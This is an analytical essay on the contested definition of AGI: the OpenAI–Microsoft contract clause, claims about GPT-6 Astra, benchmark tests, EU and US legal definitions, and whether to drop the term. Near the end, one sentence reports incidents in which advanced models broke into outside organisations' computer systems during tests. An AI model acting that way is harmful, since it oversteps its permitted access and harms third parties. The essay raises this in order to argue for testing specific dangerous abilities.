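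In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft took the final decision away from OpenAI's board by requiring a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The verdict also mattered less than before, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI. A positive verdict would still end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's exclusive rights. In the announcement, the companies did not name the panel's members or say what test they would use.

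The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms, under which OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (both quoted in Willison, 2026). Microsoft (2026) adds that the percentage stays the same, that the total is capped, and that its licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the old clause by name, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take the phrase about progress to mean that the clause is no longer in force.

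The revenue share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. On revenue of $50 billion a year, that is $10 billion, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to want an early verdict from the panel and Microsoft an equally strong reason to want a late one. The new terms replace the verdict with dates and a cap, which an accountant can check. Both companies described the result as clearer and more predictable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

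### The claims of September 2026

A little over four months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release of GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of "the AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his prediction at the press conference on 3 September that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". In an interview, he said that, for him personally, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

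Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have had to convince a panel before a declaration of AGI had any effect. By September 2026, Brockman did not have to convince anyone, and his statements changed nothing in the Microsoft agreement. They were also hard to disprove, because one was a forecast of what people would say in a few years and the other was a personal opinion.

Outside evaluators were more careful. Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, said in a comment for OpenAI's announcement that Astra was the best model his foundation had tested, but he declined to call it AGI. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, objected that OpenAI had changed several published results after the launch. Astra's reported hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2.0% and back.

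Whether Astra was a large advance depended on the measure. It did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ARC Prize's games. But Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis gave both models the same score, 61, on its general index, and that Astra ranked lower than Sol on the firm's version of GDPval, the test of office work. Someone who defines AGI by efficient learning could therefore see Astra as a big step towards it, while a definition based on paid work could imply no progress or even a small step backwards.

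### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which organizes the field's yearly conference, reviewed the claims a week after the launch. It compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, starting with Turing's imitation game. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to go into a stranger's house and make coffee. The tests also include Nilsson's employment test and the Levels of AGI.

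The comparison showed that Astra has strong results in mathematics, programming and computer use, but that nobody has tested it directly on several other abilities that researchers count as part of general intelligence. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Relying on it is reasonable for conversation, since Astra is unlikely to be worse at that than its predecessors, but the GDPval result shows that a newer model can do worse at some things.

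The society also separates Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is impressive if it is correct, but a claim that Astra is AGI has to rely on what Astra itself can do. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, just as the bundle of specialists can do many things when its parts are combined.

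Test results alone can't show which tests a system must pass to count as AGI. Suppose Astra passed 12 tests out of 20. It would be AGI if passing any one test were enough, but not if passing all of them were required, and the results give no reason to prefer either rule. Some of the tests also measure quite different abilities. A robot could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen without being able to read, while Astra can draft a contract but couldn't make the coffee because it has no hands.

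One entry on the list has a pass mark. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, agreed on ten very different tasks and said in advance that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to these criteria in his reply to Huang. The agreement stops Marcus and Brundage from moving the threshold after seeing the results, but it doesn't bind anyone else, so Brockman and Huang can still do so.

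### Legal definitions

Governments have so far avoided ruling on AGI. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead regulates "general-purpose AI models". These models must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for use in many other products. They don't have to match human performance on any task. The Act's introductory text suggests that a model should qualify if it has at least a billion weights and was trained on a large amount of data in the way language models are. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would probably qualify, although it fails nearly every definition of AGI.

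The Act has stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the comparison is again not with people. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is a crude measure of ability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, without deciding how to compare a model with people.

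On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications. The new name already had another meaning, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a machine that is far better than the best humans at nearly everything, which is a higher standard than almost any definition of AGI.

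The order gives the new name a much wider meaning. It covers whatever an existing federal statute calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the statute defines this as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That definition includes spam filters and the 1997 chess computer Deep Blue.

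This was meant to be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the abilities of today's systems. The order describes these abilities in phrases such as "unlock new forms of creativity", which would be hard to turn into a legal test. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public and that only Congress can change the statute.

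On the day the proposal was due, Trump wrote instead that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. Neither Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* nor The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) mentions a proposed definition in its coverage of the remark. The adviser may have sent one to the president privately or missed the deadline. The Straits Times adds that a binding rule would probably need a formal process that weighs its costs, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

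California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued his own order the day after Trump's, telling state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". He argues in the order that renaming a thing cannot hide a failure to deal with its risks, as reported in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*. The Governor of California's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), says the order will "actually define" artificial intelligence, but the order only specifies which name to use.

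The laws Newsom signed on the same day will probably matter more. One prohibits employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, and another prohibits lawyers from delegating their core work to it. Such laws don't need a definition of AGI, because a simple program that dismisses people can do as much harm as an advanced one.

The two legal definitions give very different results on the five cases.

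| Case | EU: general-purpose AI model | US order: "Super Intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No, since it plays only board games | Yes |
| GPT-3 | Probably | Yes |
| Bundle of specialists | No, since each model in it does one task | Yes |
| Ordinary adult | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes |

The European definition excludes the bundle because it applies to individual models, not to the product a customer sees. Most definitions based on performance or paid work cannot exclude the bundle. The American definition includes every machine in the table, so it can't distinguish general systems from narrow ones.

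### Why the argument continues

Aguilera Briones takes one explanation from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued in the 1950s that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". Calling a country a democracy both describes and praises it. People also give different weight to the components of democracy, such as elections and equal rights. Each side knows that others use the word differently but continues to defend its own use.

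"AGI" has several of these features, so Aguilera Briones predicts that more evidence about what systems can do will not by itself end the dispute. His example is a 2023 claim by a group of researchers that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. Their critics largely agreed about what the model had done but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence. The argument over Astra was similar. Some people questioned the scores, but ARC Prize accepted them and still refused to call the model AGI.

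Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets another of Gallie's conditions, that the rival groups recognise a common model example. The ordinary adult seems a good candidate. Most people in the dispute start with human intelligence and then pick out the part that matters to them, such as the range of things an adult can do or how easily they learn. Goldfeder and colleagues are an exception, since they deny that an ordinary adult's intelligence is general.

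One way to find out how deep a disagreement goes is to restate it without the disputed word. Two people might disagree about whether Astra is AGI but agree that it learns small games faster than people do, and that nobody has shown it can do most paid work. Without the word "AGI", they may have nothing left to argue about. Some of the disagreement over AGI is only about the word. But an employer and a scientist might still disagree about which of those two facts matters more, and a better test could not settle that.

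Money is another explanation. OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in the panel's verdict, and Nvidia sells the chips that developers buy when they expect rapid progress. Critics have interests too, since ARC Prize can continue its work only while machines fall short of people in some way. Aguilera Briones is right that an interested party's definition may still be correct. He therefore proposes an audit covering who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may revise it.

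The audit applies well to the Microsoft clause. The 2025 panel was an improvement because it took certification away from OpenAI's board. But Microsoft and OpenAI still controlled the definition and could revise the process whenever they both agreed, and in April 2026 they abolished it. A country that had tied a regulation to the panel's verdict would have lost the regulation's trigger without being consulted. To avoid this, a country would need what Aguilera Briones calls "definitional sovereignty", the ability of public institutions to challenge, certify and revise the categories they adopt from companies.

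Commercial interest explains why executives make claims without naming a test, but not why people with little to gain also disagree. Chen and colleagues, who think language models already have general intelligence, are academics, and so are two of the three people who wrote the main reply to them. Commercial interest also doesn't always push executives in one direction. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned whether the term is useful while the company raises money on the promise of AGI.

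Another possibility is that "AGI" is vague only in the ordinary way that "tall" is. "Tall" has no exact threshold, yet people argue only about those of middling height. If "AGI" is similar, disputes should be rare when systems are far below the threshold, common when they are near it, and rare again once they are well past it. The first part of this pattern has held. Nobody seriously proposed that Deep Blue was AGI, and the arguments became loud only with the language models of 2023. On this view, the current dispute is a sign that the threshold is close, and it will end once systems are well past that threshold, even if nobody wins the argument.

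The comparison with height fails because height is a single quantity. Two people who disagree about where "tall" begins still agree on who is taller. With AGI, they may disagree even about which system ranks higher, since the adult is better than Astra at learning a trade but can discuss far fewer subjects. The period in dispute also becomes very long when definitions measure different things. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought models had crossed the threshold by 2023, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey does not expect AGI, as the survey defines it, before 2050. Vagueness explains why the argument intensified when it did, but the other explanations are also needed to account for differences this large.

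### Whether to drop the term

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), argue that using AGI as a research goal does harm. It creates an illusion of consensus, because researchers who use the same word assume they have the same aim. It also encourages what they call generality debt, in which people put off deciding what a system is for because they expect it to do everything. A hospital waiting for AGI, for example, may never specify which scans a system should read or how many mistakes are acceptable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific and more varied goals, and a larger say for people outside the field in choosing them.

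Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The first nuclear test was an unmistakable event with immediate consequences. They expect no such moment for AGI, because the effects of a new technology depend on how people adopt it, which takes years or decades. If AGI is defined by its economic effects, people can recognise it only long afterwards, and if it is defined by abilities, its arrival need not have any immediate effect. Companies and governments would therefore have no reason to plan around a declaration that AGI has arrived.

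Events in September 2026 seem to support them, since Brockman's claim had no contractual or legal effect. But this is partly because OpenAI and Microsoft had already removed the one arrangement under which it would have mattered. Slow adoption is also less reassuring about dangerous abilities, which a model can use before any customer has adopted it. Live Science describes incidents in which advanced models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. This risk is a reason to watch for specific abilities such as hacking, which a developer can test for without deciding whether the model is AGI.

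One argument for keeping the term is that people need some way to distinguish a chess program from a system that can take up many kinds of work, and "narrow" and "general" do this well enough for many purposes. Biologists have also never agreed on one definition of "species", which is awkward for classifying bacteria and some plants, but they still use the word, and governments pass laws to protect endangered species.

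Replacing the term "AGI" would also leave the hard decisions unmade, as Goldfeder and colleagues' "superhuman adaptable intelligence" does. The American order shows that even a term with a fairly clear meaning can suddenly lose it. If researchers stopped using "AGI", the companies that have made it their goal might well keep using it, with fewer people able to ask them what they mean.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have the stronger case about research plans, which need specific goals anyway. In ordinary conversation, the term "AGI" does little harm if speakers say which definition they mean. Contracts and laws need more than a stated definition, because somebody has to determine whether the condition has been met. A workable condition would be that a system succeeds at eight of ten agreed tasks in front of named examiners, even if half the field refused to call the system AGI.
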